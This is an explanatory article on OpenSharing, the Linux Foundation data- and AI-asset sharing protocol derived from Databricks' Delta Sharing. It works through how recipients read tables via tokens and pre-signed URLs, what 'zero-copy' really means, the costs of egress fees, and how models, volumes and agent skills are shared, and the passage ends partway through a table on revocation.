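# OpenSharing: the Linux Foundation project for exchanging AI assets and data

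## The launch and the ideas needed to follow it

OpenSharing is an open protocol for giving another organisation access to data and AI assets. A protocol is a published set of rules for how two computer systems exchange requests and answers. This one covers how an outside organisation finds out what it may read, proves who it is and gets to the files. By AI assets the project means AI models, agent skills, and the documents, images and other unstructured data that AI systems use. An agent skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent loads to do one particular kind of job. (An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task in several steps, using other software as it goes.)

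The Linux Foundation launched OpenSharing on 10 June 2026. Databricks, which developed the protocol and contributed it to the foundation, published its own announcement the same day. The Linux Foundation (2026) and Databricks (2026) both described the project, in almost the same words, as an evolution of Delta Sharing, a protocol for sharing tables that Databricks introduced in 2021, so most of the mechanism for sharing tables is five years old.

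The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Besides the Linux operating system, it hosts Kubernetes, which runs programs across large groups of machines, and PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. Competing companies often work on the same Foundation project, so the Foundation suits a protocol whose inventor wants rivals to adopt it.

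Databricks sells a platform for storing and analysing data and building AI applications. The creators of Apache Spark, an open-source program for processing very large data sets, founded the company in 2013, and more than 20,000 organisations now use its products. Databricks timed the announcement for just before its Data + AI Summit in San Francisco, as ITdaily's *New OpenSharing protocol brings data and AI together* noted. The company also sells a product called OpenSharing, so it has both a commercial and a technical interest in the protocol's success.

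### Sending copies or staying on one platform

Suppose a financial data company adds the closing prices of several thousand bonds to one large table every evening, and a bank pays to use that table. The company has also written an agent skill, which includes instructions for the bank's AI agents on, for instance, which of two price columns includes accrued interest and what to do about a bond that did not trade that day. Databricks used a similar example in its release, in which a data provider shares a skill so that its customers' agents can use its data properly.

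*Delta Sharing* (Puttaswamy, Chakankar and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that Databricks' customers had tried for sharing data before 2021. The older was to send files, typically over FTP, a file-transfer protocol that some industries have used for decades. With this method, the company would have had to build and maintain a process that prepared the data for each customer, and it would have needed bigger servers as the data and the customer list grew. The bank would have had to load each delivery into its own systems, and its copy would have been out of date as soon as the company corrected a price.

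The other method was to use the sharing feature of a commercial data warehouse, such as Snowflake, Google's BigQuery or Amazon's Redshift. The bank read the company's table where it was stored instead of receiving a copy, but this worked only if both were customers of the same warehouse. Most warehouses also kept data in proprietary formats, so anyone who wanted to use a different tool had to go through the warehouse's software and pay to do so.

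Puttaswamy and colleagues work for Databricks, which competes with those suppliers, and they rely on conversations with their own customers. That makes it hard to judge how much trouble the limits caused. But a feature that connects two customers of one warehouse clearly doesn't help a bank that uses another.

Databricks (2021) announced Delta Sharing on 26 May 2021 as a way to avoid this choice. The company leaves its table in its own cloud storage. The bank's software requests the table from a server and, if the bank has permission, receives temporary web addresses from which it reads the files directly. The warehouses already let one of their customers read another's table without storing a second copy. The new feature of Delta Sharing was that the reader could use a different supplier's software.

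The Foundation's involvement also predates the news of June 2026. In October 2019 the Linux Foundation (2019) announced that it would host Delta Lake, Databricks' open-source project for storing large tables. Delta Sharing began as part of Delta Lake, so in 2021 Databricks said it was donating Delta Sharing to the Foundation. In 2026 the protocol left Delta Lake and became a separate project with a new name and a wider scope.

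By then it had a substantial number of users. Puttaswamy and colleagues reported more than 4,000 organisations in 2025. *Introducing OpenSharing*, Databricks' launch post by Han, Gaur and colleagues, reports over 28,000 recipients, with 33% of shares crossing platforms through open connectors, which let an outside tool use the protocol. These are the company's own counts, and organisations and recipients are different measures, so the two totals can't be compared to measure growth. The 33% is more telling because cross-platform sharing was the reason for having an open protocol.

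### The basic terms

In the example, the financial data company is the provider, the organisation that shares something, and the bank is the recipient, the one that gets access. Technically, a recipient is more like a login than an institution. The Delta Sharing specification, as it stood in November 2025, defines a recipient as a "principal" (an identity in a computer system) that has a bearer token, a secret string that gives access to whoever holds it. If forty analysts at the bank query the price table, the provider's server treats them all as the same recipient, as Puttaswamy and colleagues point out, so the bank has to tell them apart.

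A share is a named, read-only collection of items that a provider opens to chosen recipients. Under the Delta Sharing specification, a share contains schemas, which are groups of tables. The company might create a share called "bond data" with a schema called "daily" that holds the closing prices.

A recipient can read everything in a share. If the company also sells credit ratings but the bank has paid only for prices, the company has to put the ratings in a separate share. Anything the company later adds to the bond share becomes available to the bank automatically. This is convenient for price history, but it also means the bank can read a table added by mistake. The company can withdraw the bank's access at any time.

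The sharing server is the program that checks the recipient's credentials and sends back details of where and how to read the shared items. Databricks has one built into its platform. An organisation can also run a self-hosted server, using the open-source code on its own machines.

A table format is a set of conventions for storing a large table as many files plus a record of changes. Puttaswamy and colleagues explain how Delta Lake, one such format, keeps this record. The table is a folder of data files in Parquet, a common open file format, with a subfolder that holds a log. Each change to the table creates a new version by adding a numbered entry to the log, which lists the data files added or removed.

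Say the company discovers on Tuesday that some of Monday's bond prices were wrong. It writes a new file with the right prices and adds a log entry that replaces the old file with the new one in the table. The old file can stay in the folder, because Delta Lake lets users go back to earlier versions. A program that read every file in the folder would therefore find both sets of prices, and it would need the log to tell which was current.

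Apache Iceberg is another open table format. It also stores data in Parquet files but records changes differently, so software written for one format may not be able to read the other's records. Delta Sharing avoids part of this problem because the sharing server reads the log and identifies the files that make up the table. The bank's software only needs to read Parquet.

### The three additions

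Databricks announced three extensions to this arrangement, the first of which adds AI assets. The financial data company can put its agent skill in the share beside the price table, and when it improves the instructions, the bank reads the new version from the source. Otherwise, the company would have to send a new file to every customer and rely on each one to install it.

Microsoft, which offers Databricks on its Azure cloud, describes skills to its users as text files with a header stating when and how to use them, so a skill may be quite simple. In TechTarget's *Databricks intros OpenSharing, a new standard for sharing AI*, Akram Chetibi, a director of product management at Databricks, said the company included skills and similar assets because organisations had begun to share models, skills and prompts between companies, and "everyone was cobbling together their own approach."

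Sharing models and files was less new than the announcements imply. In 2025 Puttaswamy and colleagues had already described how Databricks customers could share machine-learning models and volumes (governed folders of files that are not tables) with one another, and said they were working to bring the method to the open-source version. OpenSharing launched with a promise to extend this sharing to every platform, but according to Databricks' *What is OpenSharing?*, the company's own service still offered skills, models and volumes only to recipients who were also on Databricks in November 2026.

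The second addition is support for Iceberg clients, which are programs that read tables through the Iceberg REST Catalog ("IRC" in the announcements), a standard web interface for finding and opening Iceberg tables. If the bank's tools already use that interface, its analysts can read the bond prices without installing a Delta Sharing connector. According to Databricks' *Read data shared with bearer tokens*, the bank needs the name of the share, plus the catalog address and bearer token from a credential file sent by the provider. The interface only handles tables, so the bank can use it to get the prices but not the skill.

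The third is on-premises storage, where data sits on machines in an organisation's own buildings or in a private cloud. Some organisations cannot move certain data to a public cloud because of regulation or cost. Under the new arrangement, storage suppliers build a sharing server into their products, and a cloud platform can then read from it. If the financial data company kept its price table in its own data centre, it could still share the table with a bank that works in the cloud. MinIO, one of these suppliers, documents a read-only service for tables that works with Databricks and other programs that support the Delta protocol.

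Databricks gave conflicting accounts of how much of this existed in June. In its press release, the company named Everpure, MinIO and Qumulo as partners providing a managed service "today". In the launch post, Han and colleagues listed only MinIO's service as generally available. Everpure's was in private preview, and Qumulo's private preview was due "soon". The launch post is more specific and less flattering to the company, which is a reason to prefer it.

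### Three things with one name

The name OpenSharing refers to a protocol, a body of code and a commercial product. Han and colleagues distinguish the protocol, a published specification that any supplier may implement, from the product, "Databricks OpenSharing". The product is Databricks' own implementation, which the company combines with other parts of its platform, including Unity Catalog, its system for recording data and AI assets and controlling who may use them.

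The open-source code implements the specification, and anyone can run it without buying anything from Databricks. Puttaswamy and colleagues date Delta Sharing's public code to April 2021, a month before the announcement. They list a reference server and more than fifteen open-source clients for Spark, Python, R and other tools.

Databricks does not always distinguish between the three. In *What is OpenSharing?* the company calls OpenSharing "the secure data sharing platform in Databricks", then an open-source project for sharing Delta tables from other platforms, and a few lines later an open protocol. Each use is correct, but a reader can easily assume that a property of one applies to another.

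The four steps that Han and colleagues give for "how OpenSharing works" describe Databricks' product. The provider begins by creating a share in Unity Catalog, which then audits every access. Databricks states in its documentation, however, that neither providers nor recipients need Unity Catalog to share data. A financial data company that ran its own server would have to check for itself what that server recorded about the bank's access. The launch post also presents several features that belong only to the product, such as SecureConnect, a Databricks-managed service for reaching storage on private networks.

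It is similarly unclear exactly what came out on 10 June. Databricks wrote that the project was "now available on GitHub", the website where many open-source projects keep their code. The Foundation more cautiously said that information on how to contribute to the protocol or integrate it would be available "soon", on GitHub and on the project's own site. Both statements can be true, since code can go online before the instructions for contributors do. The Linux Foundation (2026) issued a corrected version the same day. The only change it listed was to the link behind the words "OpenSharing on GitHub", and the word "soon" remained.

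In June 2026, *OpenSharing aims to break down proprietary data silos in the AI world*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, confirmed that the project was on GitHub but described the complete specification as still to come there. The material published so far did not explain in detail how a recipient would prove its identity, so the article relied on what was known of Delta Sharing. An engineer who wanted to build a sharing server for agent skills that month could therefore find the project, but perhaps not the full specification.

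## How a recipient reads shared data without being sent a copy

For tables, at least, an engineer in June 2026 could already use the Delta Sharing specification, on which OpenSharing builds. It lists the requests that a client (the recipient's software) can make and the responses that a server can give. The details below follow its April 2026 text. The sharing server, which heise online calls a "control plane", controls who may read what, while the files go straight from the financial data company's storage to the bank's client.

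### From the credential file to the table

The bank starts with a small text file, known as a profile file. When the company registers the bank as a recipient, the bank gets a link from which to download it. The contents look like this:

```json
{
  "shareCredentialsVersion": 1,
  "endpoint": "<address of the company's sharing server>",
  "bearerToken": "<secret string>",
  "expirationTime": "2026-12-31T00:00:00Z"
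}
```

The client sends the bearer token with every request to the server. The token's expiry date is optional, and a client may treat a token without one as permanent.

The bank can now look around. One request lists the shares that its token opens, another the schemas in a share and a third the tables in a schema. There is also a shortcut that lists every table in a share at once. The specification doesn't allow spaces in names, so the share from the earlier example becomes "bond_data". This is the request for the tables in its "daily" schema, with the answer below it:

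```
GET /shares/bond_data/schemas/daily/tables

{
  "items": [
    {
      "share": "bond_data",
      "schema": "daily",
      "name": "closing_prices",
      "location": "<the table's folder in cloud storage>",
      "accessModes": ["url", "dir"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The "accessModes" line lists how the bank may read this table. "url" means a separate address for each file, and "dir" means temporary credentials for the whole folder.

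Most analysts never see these messages because the connector handles the requests. According to Delta Lake's *Read Delta Sharing Tables*, a Spark user only has to give the location of the profile file, followed by the names of the share, schema and table. Descriptions of the protocol call the data "live" because each query reads the most recent version of the table. A chart already on the screen stays the same until someone runs the query again.

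### A query for seven days of prices

Suppose the price table covers the year from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. The company adds one file every evening, so there are 365 files. Each file has the prices of 5,000 bonds and takes up 2 MB, so the whole table takes up 730 MB. That is a realistic size. Puttaswamy and colleagues looked at queries on shared tables in October 2024 and found that, when the client sent no filter, over 83% of queries read less than 1 GB.

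An analyst wants the prices for 2 to 8 March. The client puts the dates in its request:

```
POST /shares/bond_data/schemas/daily/tables/closing_prices/query

{
  "predicateHints": ["date >= '2026-03-02'", "date <= '2026-03-08'"]
}
```

The server checks that the token gives access to the share. It then reads the table's log to find the files that make up the current version. The company has partitioned the table by date, which means that each file covers a single date and the log records which one. The server can therefore rule out 358 files without opening them. Its answer has one line for each item (abridged here):

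```
{"protocol": {"minReaderVersion": 1}}
{"metaData": {"partitionColumns": ["date"], ...}}
{"file": {"id": "f336", "size": 2000000,
          "partitionValues": {"date": "2026-03-02"},
          "url": "<pre-signed URL>"}}
   ... five more files, for 3 to 7 March ...
{"file": {"id": "f342", "size": 2000000,
          "partitionValues": {"date": "2026-03-08"},
          "url": "<pre-signed URL>"}}
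```

This list is a few kilobytes long. The client downloads seven files from the seven addresses, a total of 14 MB, or about 2% of the table.

Under the specification, the dates are hints, and a server that can't interpret a condition may skip it and return files that don't match. The client must therefore apply the conditions again to whatever it receives. This rule makes a basic server easier to write, because the analyst gets the right answer even if the server ignores every hint. However, such a server would list all 365 files, and a client that downloaded every file would transfer 730 MB to find one week of prices. A better client would check the date on each line of the list and skip the files it didn't need.

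Filtering also applies to whole files, so how well it works depends on how the company arranges its table. Suppose the analyst wants the price of a single bond on every day of the year. Besides the dates, the log can hold statistics for each file, such as the lowest and highest value in a column, which a server can use to rule files out. But every evening's file covers all 5,000 bonds, so the bond falls within the range of every file. The server has to list all 365 files, which hold 1.8 million rows, though the analyst needs only 365 of those rows. Parquet stores columns separately, so a good reader can fetch only the columns it needs, but it still has to open every file.

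Puttaswamy and colleagues measured how much time filtering saves. They made three tables of synthetic sales data, with 10, 100 and 1,000 files, and queried them from Databricks' SQL engine. Reading all of the largest table through the protocol took 62 seconds. When the client requested only one sales region and the server filtered the files, the read took 7.76 seconds. For the smallest table, the filter made little difference (2.99 seconds against 3.58).

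Databricks also ran the unfiltered query directly on the source tables. This took 53 seconds for the largest table, so sharing added about 17% to the query time. Across the three tables, it added between 13% and roughly 30%. Databricks was testing its own product, and the tests didn't include a reader in another cloud, where the network could add more time.

### Keeping the answer correct

If the connection broke after the fifth file on the list, the client might mistake five days of prices for the full week. To prevent this mistake, the specification lets the client ask the server to finish with a closing line. If the server agrees to send one, the client must report an error when the line doesn't arrive. The server can also put an error message in the closing line, since by then it may already have sent the code that means the request succeeded.

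Each file keeps the same "id" from one request to the next, although its address changes. A client may save the files it has read and use the ids to recognise them later. If the analyst next asks for 3 to 9 March, a client that saved the earlier files downloads only one more, which is 2 MB instead of 14 MB. If the company then corrects Tuesday's prices, the replacement file has a new id, so the client can detect the change and download the new file. A client can also make a small request for just the table's version number to check whether its saved files might be out of date.

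Some tables can't be read correctly from a list of Parquet files alone. Delta Lake can delete a row by recording its position in a small extra file, called a deletion vector, without changing the data file. A client that read only the data file would still return the deleted row. For these tables, the server sends the entries from the table's log, with pre-signed URLs in place of the file names. The client can build a small log of its own from these entries and use Delta Lake's software to read the table. A client that supports only lists of Parquet files needs an update to read these tables correctly.

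### Pre-signed URLs

A pre-signed URL is a web address that lets whoever has it read one stored file for a short time. The company's sharing server creates it by adding a signature and an expiry time to the file's ordinary address. When the bank's client uses the address, the storage service checks the signature and sends the file. The bank doesn't need an account with the company's cloud supplier or a password for the company's storage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer a version of this feature.

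The client reads directly from cloud storage, so it can fetch many files at once without the sharing server becoming a bottleneck. The addresses expire on their own, so the company doesn't need to keep track of them. Puttaswamy and colleagues set the default lifetime to one hour, but let clients renew the addresses a limited number of times because a large query can take longer.

During that hour, anyone who gets hold of the address can read the file. Some organisations don't accept this risk. In *Support for JWT-secured download URLs in Delta Sharing protocol* on GitHub, a user called bond- reported that an internal security team had advised against pre-signed URLs, and asked for a way to download files with a signed token that the client would send separately from the address.

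In its documentation, Databricks defends the URLs by saying that they are short-lived, go only to recipients who already have access, and give them no additional access. That is a good answer to the concern that a recipient might see too much, but it doesn't deal with a URL that leaks to someone else. For leaks, Puttaswamy and colleagues recommend that providers turn on their cloud supplier's logging, which records when someone uses a URL.

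### Credentials for a whole directory

Signing one address for each file becomes expensive when there are very many files. According to Puttaswamy and colleagues, a table of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) may have millions of them, and the sharing server has to work through a long log before it can sign anything. Directory access avoids most of this work. The client asks for temporary credentials, and the server sends one set for the folder that contains the table:

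```
POST /shares/bond_data/schemas/daily/tables/closing_prices/temporary-table-credentials

{
  "credentials": {
    "location": "<the table's folder in cloud storage>",
    "awsTempCredentials": {"sessionToken": "<secret string>", ...},
    "expirationTime": 1775005200000
  }
}
```

The client itself then reads the log in the folder to find the seven files that cover the week. It downloads the same 14 MB of prices, plus the parts of the log it needs.

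Databricks first used this method between its own customers. Adding it to the open protocol was proposed on the Delta Sharing project's GitHub pages, on the grounds that query engines able to read the log could use their own caching and other optimisations. The method was in the specification by April 2026.

| | URL access | Directory access |
|---|---|---|
| What the server sends | One pre-signed URL per file | One set of credentials for the table's folder |
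| What reads the table's log | The server | The client |
| What the bank can open in the example | The seven files on the list | All 365 files, the log and any old files still in the folder |
| What the client must be able to do | Make web requests and read Parquet (for simple tables) | Read Delta Lake tables in that supplier's cloud storage |
| Where it works best | Simple tools and small or medium tables | Tables with very many files |

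When the company corrects Monday's prices, the file with the wrong prices can stay in the folder. With URL access, the bank gets an address only for the corrected file, unless the company has chosen to share the table's history. Directory credentials let the bank read the old file too. They also leave the company's sharing server with less information, because a request for them doesn't contain a date range. To find out which days the bank read, the company would have to look at its storage logs.

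A server can offer both URL and directory access for the same table. If it doesn't list any method, the client defaults to URL access. An older client that supports only URL access gets an error if it tries to read a table offered only by directory. According to Databricks' documentation, Iceberg clients make a different sequence of requests but also receive temporary credentials for the data files.

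### What zero-copy means

Han and colleagues sum up this arrangement in their launch post as "Data never moves". Databricks uses the term "zero-copy" in its press release and promises that cloud platforms can connect to on-premises data "with no data movement".

In zero-copy sharing, the recipient reads from the provider's storage and nobody has to maintain a second stored copy. The bank's query for a week of prices is an example. The company keeps one table, and the bank doesn't run a nightly job to load new files. If the company corrects a price on Tuesday, the bank's next query picks up the correction.

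In the example, 14 MB still moved from the company's storage to the bank's computers, and an unfiltered query would have moved the whole table. Over time, zero-copy sharing can move more data than copying. If forty analysts at the bank each read the full table every day and their software saves none of it, 29 GB crosses the network daily. A bank with its own copy would need only the new 2 MB file each evening.

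OpenSharing reduces the number of stored copies an organisation has to look after, but any data a recipient reads still leaves the organisation. If a cloud service reads a table of patients from a hospital's data centre, the hospital still has to establish whether it may send those rows to the service. This matters for regulated organisations such as European banks and hospitals, which heise online expects to use the protocol. heise online argues that the protocol makes it easier to comply with data protection law because the data stays physically where it is and cloud AI services can use it without anyone moving it, but only the stored original stays in place.

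A share is read-only, so the bank can't change the company's table, but the protocol doesn't prevent it from saving the rows it reads. The protocol even includes ids to help a client reuse files it has saved. In the examples for the Delta Sharing Python client, one command loads a shared table into the memory of the analyst's computer, and the analyst could write it to disk with a second. The bank keeps any prices it has saved even if the company later withdraws its access.

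### When the provider's side makes a copy

Sometimes the company wants to share only part of a table. For example, the bank may have paid for data on government bonds but not corporate ones, while every evening's file contains both. The company can define a view, a saved query that shows only the government bonds. But a pre-signed URL for the original file would give the bank data on all 5,000 bonds, and the company would have to trust the bank's software to hide the corporate ones.

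Puttaswamy and colleagues solved this by dividing query engines into trusted and untrusted. A trusted engine applies filters that the user can't get around, so the sharing server gives it access to the original table and the filters it must apply. For an untrusted engine, the provider's side first runs the query and stores the result for the recipient to read, which is called materialising the view. Databricks' server treats every engine from outside Databricks as untrusted.

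If the bank uses Power BI or another outside tool, its view of government bonds is a second stored copy. According to Databricks' documentation, the copy is temporary and sits in the company's storage, under the same parent location as the original. Neither the company nor the bank has to update it by hand. The copy takes up space, and when the bank uses an outside tool, the company pays for the computing.

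If the bank is also a Databricks customer and uses serverless compute, where Databricks runs the machines, its query reads the original table and nobody pays for a materialised copy. If the bank uses Databricks' older "classic" compute in a separate account, the company's side still does the filtering, but the bank pays for it. In most cases, Databricks also materialises foreign tables, which another catalog system manages, on the provider's side. Recipients therefore read directly from the source for ordinary tables, but often not for views.

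### Storage behind a firewall

The bank can read the data directly only if its computers can reach the company's storage. If the company keeps that storage on a private network, the firewall blocks the request even when the bank has a valid address. The company's network staff then have to add each recipient's internet addresses to a list of permitted addresses. Han and colleagues report that this can take weeks for every new recipient.

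Databricks' product for this problem is SecureConnect, a proxy that passes requests and data from one network to another. A company sharing data connects its storage to the proxy once, and all its recipients read through it. Databricks' *Delta Sharing SecureConnect* names the travel technology company Amadeus as a user and describes the result as zero-copy sharing with storage that stays behind firewalls.

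For ordinary tables that description fits the definition, because a proxy can pass data on without storing it. But the bank now reads the company's data through machines that Databricks runs instead of directly from the company's storage, so the speed depends on those machines as well. For views, SecureConnect leads to more copying, because Databricks always materialises the view on the provider's side, even for recipients who could otherwise have read the original table.

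### Egress fees

Cloud suppliers usually charge an egress fee for data that leaves a region (a group of data centres in one area) or leaves their cloud altogether. The supplier bills the owner of the storage, so under live sharing the provider pays any egress fee when a recipient reads the data. According to Databricks' documentation, there is no fee when both sides are in the same region. With SecureConnect, Databricks rather than the cloud supplier bills for the transfer.

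The company can't easily predict the bill, because it depends on how many banks read the table, where they are and how often they query it. Suppose the company has a hundred customers like the bank, all in other regions, and forty analysts at each one read the full table once a day. At an assumed five cents a gigabyte, the company would pay $146 a day, or about $53,000 a year, to deliver a table that grows by 2 MB a day. If every analyst asked for only one week of prices and the filters worked, the cost would fall to $2.80 a day.

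Puttaswamy and colleagues discuss ways to cut the fees, and the main ones involve making copies. Each recipient can keep its own copy and fetch only the changes. Or the provider can put a replica in each region where it has many customers and direct them to the nearest one. For the hundred banks, with the unfiltered queries, the amounts would be:

| Arrangement | Data leaving the company's region each day | Extra stored copies |
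|---|---|---|
| Every query reads the original table | 2,920 GB | None |
| Each bank keeps its own copy | 0.2 GB | 100 |
| The company keeps replicas in three other regions | 0.006 GB | 3 |

Copying the data would add a one-time transfer of 73 GB for the banks' own copies or about 2 GB for the three replicas. The company would also have to pay for the extra storage and keep the replicas up to date.

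The company can also move the shared table to Cloudflare R2, a storage service with no egress fees. It pays once to transfer the data there, a cost Puttaswamy and colleagues consider negligible next to the savings for a provider with many recipients or frequent queries. If the original stays in its first cloud, the company also has to keep the R2 copy up to date.

Many providers are likely to face this choice. In the workload that Puttaswamy and colleagues studied, about 44% of access to shared data was between two Databricks users. Access across clouds made up 9 percentage points of that, and the other 35 were split evenly between access within a region and access across regions of the same cloud. So about 60% of access between Databricks users crossed a region or cloud boundary, where a fee could apply. The figures count access rather than gigabytes, so they don't show how much anyone paid.

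A provider can share a table without replicating it, but replication may be cheaper for a popular table with distant readers. Databricks' *Monitor and manage OpenSharing egress costs (for providers)* begins by contrasting OpenSharing with platforms that require replication, then offers providers tools to track their egress fees and instructions for replicating data. In a guide to sharing within global companies, Databricks recommends a local copy when many users in a region often read the same tables.

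Global Distribution, which Han and colleagues announced in the same post where they wrote "Data never moves", automates this. It copies shared data to other regions and clouds, and recipients read the nearest replica, so the provider doesn't pay an egress fee for each query. The provider still pays to send out updates, but can estimate that cost from how much the table changes and how many places hold a replica. In June 2026 Databricks listed SecureConnect as a public preview and Global Distribution as a private preview, so only selected customers could use the automatic replicas at launch.

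## What changes when the shared item is an agent skill, a model or a set of files

A table suits live sharing because software can read a small part of it and still get the right answer. The bank in the example needed only seven of the 365 price files. Models and skills don't divide up like this. The bank can't run a model with 2% of its weights, and an agent that has read half of a skill's instructions may do the job wrong.

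Volumes, models and skills are all folders of files. Puttaswamy and colleagues describe volumes and models as much like tables, except that their files needn't be in Parquet. The three differ in what the recipient's software has to do with the files.

### Volumes

Suppose the company also has a prospectus for each of its 5,000 bonds, the legal document that sets out the bond's terms. The prospectuses are PDFs, which don't fit into rows and columns, so the company keeps them in a volume. The files are in a cloud storage folder, and Unity Catalog records where the folder is and who may read it.

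A program at the bank would normally list the files in the folder and then open the one it needs. Puttaswamy and colleagues found that the requests designed for tables worked poorly for this, because listing a folder through them was either inefficient or required changes to the protocol. They solved this by issuing temporary credentials for the whole folder, as for very large tables. A client can then list a subfolder or load a model, but only if its software can handle that kind of asset, as it can when both sides use Databricks.

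Databricks may have changed the method since. In December 2026, its provider guide, *Create shares for OpenSharing*, listed volumes and models among the assets that can't use "cloud tokens", the company's name for such credentials.

When the company adds or replaces a prospectus, the bank sees the change in near real time, according to Databricks. But a folder of documents has no equivalent of a table's log. If the company replaces 200 prospectuses one by one, a program that reads the folder during the process gets a mixture of old and new documents. With a Delta table, the company could write all the new files first and switch to them with a single log entry.

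### Models

A trained AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training produced. Suppose the company has a tiny model that estimates the yield (the annual return to a buyer) of bonds that did not trade that day:

yield = 2.0 + 0.1 × years to maturity + 0.4 × rating step

The weights are 2.0, 0.1 and 0.4. The rating step turns a credit rating into a number, with AAA as 0, AA as 1 and A as 2. For an A-rated bond with ten years to run, the model gives 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.8, or 3.8%.

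The three weights are useless without the formula and the code that turns "A" into 2. If the bank wrote its own code and started counting at 1, the same bond would come out at 4.2%, with no error message. A model's folder therefore also contains a description of the inputs and outputs, any code that prepares the data, and a list of the software packages the model needs. MLflow, the open-source tool that Databricks uses to package models, saves all this with the weights.

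Models also have versions. If interest rates rise, the company may retrain the model and publish version 2, which uses 2.3 instead of 2.0. The result for the bond is now 4.1%. The bank has to record which version it used so that it can later explain why its valuation changed overnight.

Most models are far larger. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, and the bank needs a machine with enough memory to hold it.

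### Agent skills

A skill for the price table might look like this:

```
bond-prices/
├── SKILL.md                  (required)
├── scripts/
│   └── accrued_interest.py
├── references/
│   └── column_guide.md
└── assets/
    └── report_template.md
```

Only SKILL.md is compulsory. Databricks' *Extend Genie Code with agent skills* requires it to begin with a name and a description, followed by instructions in Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text. Databricks recommends step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and advice on unusual cases. The company's file could begin:

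```
---
name: bond-prices
description: How to read the closing_prices table. Use for
  any question about bond prices or the value of a holding.
---
1. To compare bonds, use clean_price. To value a holding,
   use full_price, which includes accrued interest.
2. If "traded" is false, the price comes from an earlier
   day. Tell the user which day.
```

The scripts folder holds code the agent can run, and the references folder holds longer documents it can consult. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the technical description of its service for storing skills, specifies the same layout, packed into a zip file, because both companies follow a separate standard called Agent Skills. Google Cloud also has a field for what a skill needs from its environment, such as system packages or network access. A script works only where these requirements are met, though the instructions may be readable anywhere.

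According to Databricks' *Skills support in Unity Gateway*, an agent keeps a small amount of information about each skill in its context (the text the AI model can take into account at one time) and loads the full skill only when a task calls for it. Suppose the bank has 50 skills, each with a 30-word description and 2,000 words of instructions. The descriptions take up 1,500 words, while the full instructions would take up 100,000. When an analyst asks what a holding is worth, the agent matches the question to the description of "bond-prices" and reads that skill's instructions. It opens the column guide or runs the script only if it needs to.

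The agent runs the script with the bank's computing resources, so the bank has to trust what the company put in the folder.

### Putting the assets in a share

On Databricks, the company registers the prospectuses, the model and the skill in Unity Catalog. A skill gets a three-part name and the same kinds of permissions as a table. According to Databricks' *Tutorial* on creating skills, a team that already keeps its skills on GitHub can publish them to the catalog automatically. The company then has two copies of each skill before it has shared anything, and software keeps them in sync.

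The company then opens the share and selects what to add. All the items must come from one metastore, the top-level database in which Unity Catalog keeps its records. To add everything in a schema at once, the company can run a single command:

```
ALTER SHARE bond_data ADD SCHEMA market.daily;
```

This shares the schema's tables, models, volumes and skills. Here too, the bank automatically receives anything added later, so the company should keep unfinished skills in a separate schema.

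The bank must also use Databricks to receive these assets. An administrator there creates a catalog from the share and gives colleagues read access, the only kind Databricks allows for such catalogs. The analysts can then open the prospectuses much as they would files in the bank's own volumes. For skills, Databricks runs a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Agents can use this server to find and read skills in Unity Catalog, subject to the catalog's permissions, so the bank's agents should be able to find "bond-prices" alongside the bank's own skills.

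With live access to a skill, the bank's agents start to behave differently when the company rewrites an instruction, perhaps in the middle of a month-end valuation, although nobody at the bank has changed anything. A table doesn't have this disadvantage, because a corrected price gives the agents a better number. A bank that must be able to reproduce its figures would want to keep the version of the skill it tested and compare it with each new one. A fingerprint of the folder makes the comparison easy, and Google Cloud calculates one for every skill its service stores.

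### What the open specification defines

All the steps above are part of Databricks' product. The April 2026 text of the Delta Sharing specification defines a schema as a group of tables, and a table as a Delta Lake table or a view on top of one. It does not define skills, models or volumes.

| Asset | Requests in the April 2026 specification | What a recipient on Databricks can do |
|---|---|---|
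| Table | List tables, get a table's version or description, query it, read its changes, get credentials for its folder | Query it like a local table |
| Volume | None defined | List and read the files |
| Model | None defined | Load the model and run it |
| Agent skill | None defined | Let agents find and read it (in beta) |

That text predates the OpenSharing launch by two months, so it shows where the project started. It offered directory credentials only for tables, and in November 2026 Databricks still described the open-source project as a way to share Delta tables.

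Databricks has a request that lets a recipient list the tables, functions and volumes in a provider's share. But the request is part of Databricks' own API, and a supplier that implemented only the open specification would not have to support it.

To share skills, a supplier might need to support only a few requests: list the skills in a schema, get each skill's name and description, and download a folder. Models would require more requests, because the client has to choose a version and check what software and hardware the model needs before downloading 16 GB.

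### Using the asset means copying it

In its press release, Databricks promised zero-copy access to agent skills at their source. Sharing a skill can count as zero-copy, because the bank's agents can read the company's version each time and the bank doesn't have to maintain its own.

But the agent has to load the skill to follow its instructions, and the full text then becomes part of the input to an AI model. If another company runs that model for the bank, that company receives the text too. The bank may also keep records of its agents' work, and these can contain the instructions word for word.

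The definition is harder to meet with models. To run the company's language model, the bank has to load all 16 GB of weights into its own machines' memory. This isn't strictly a stored copy, since it disappears when the machine restarts. But if the bank runs the model on ten machines that restart every night and keeps no saved copy, the machines have to fetch 160 GB from the company's storage each time. At the five cents a gigabyte assumed earlier, the company pays $8 a night, or about $2,900 a year, to deliver a model that may not have changed. It makes more sense for the bank to save the weights and fetch them again only when there is a new version, but the bank then has a second stored copy that it must keep up to date.

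Volumes fall somewhere in between. An analyst can open a single prospectus, but a bank that wants its agents to search all 5,000 will usually read every document and store extracts in a searchable index. When the company replaces a prospectus, the index stays out of date until the bank processes the new file.

Databricks is more open about copying with notebooks, which are documents that combine code with notes and results. Recipients get a shared notebook as a read-only file, but Databricks tells them they can clone it, then change and run the clone.

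### What revocation can and cannot undo

A provider on Databricks can withdraw access by closing one share to a recipient, blocking particular internet addresses, cancelling a token or deleting the recipient. For tables, none of these takes full effect immediately. According to Databricks, the server checks the recipient's permission each time it issues a cloud token, but a token it has already issued remains valid until it expires, up to an hour later. If the bank gets a token at 10:00 and the company revokes access at 10:05, the bank can keep reading the table's folder until as late as 11:00. Pre-signed URLs also keep working after access is revoked, until they expire.

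Revoking access also does not remove copies the bank has already saved, and Microsoft's *Read data shared using Delta Sharing open sharing with bearer tokens* states that recipients can make copies of shared data. This matters less to the company if a copy loses its value quickly.

| Shared item | What the bank may still have | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Price table | Saved rows and reports based on them | The history keeps its value, but the bank lacks new prices from the next evening |
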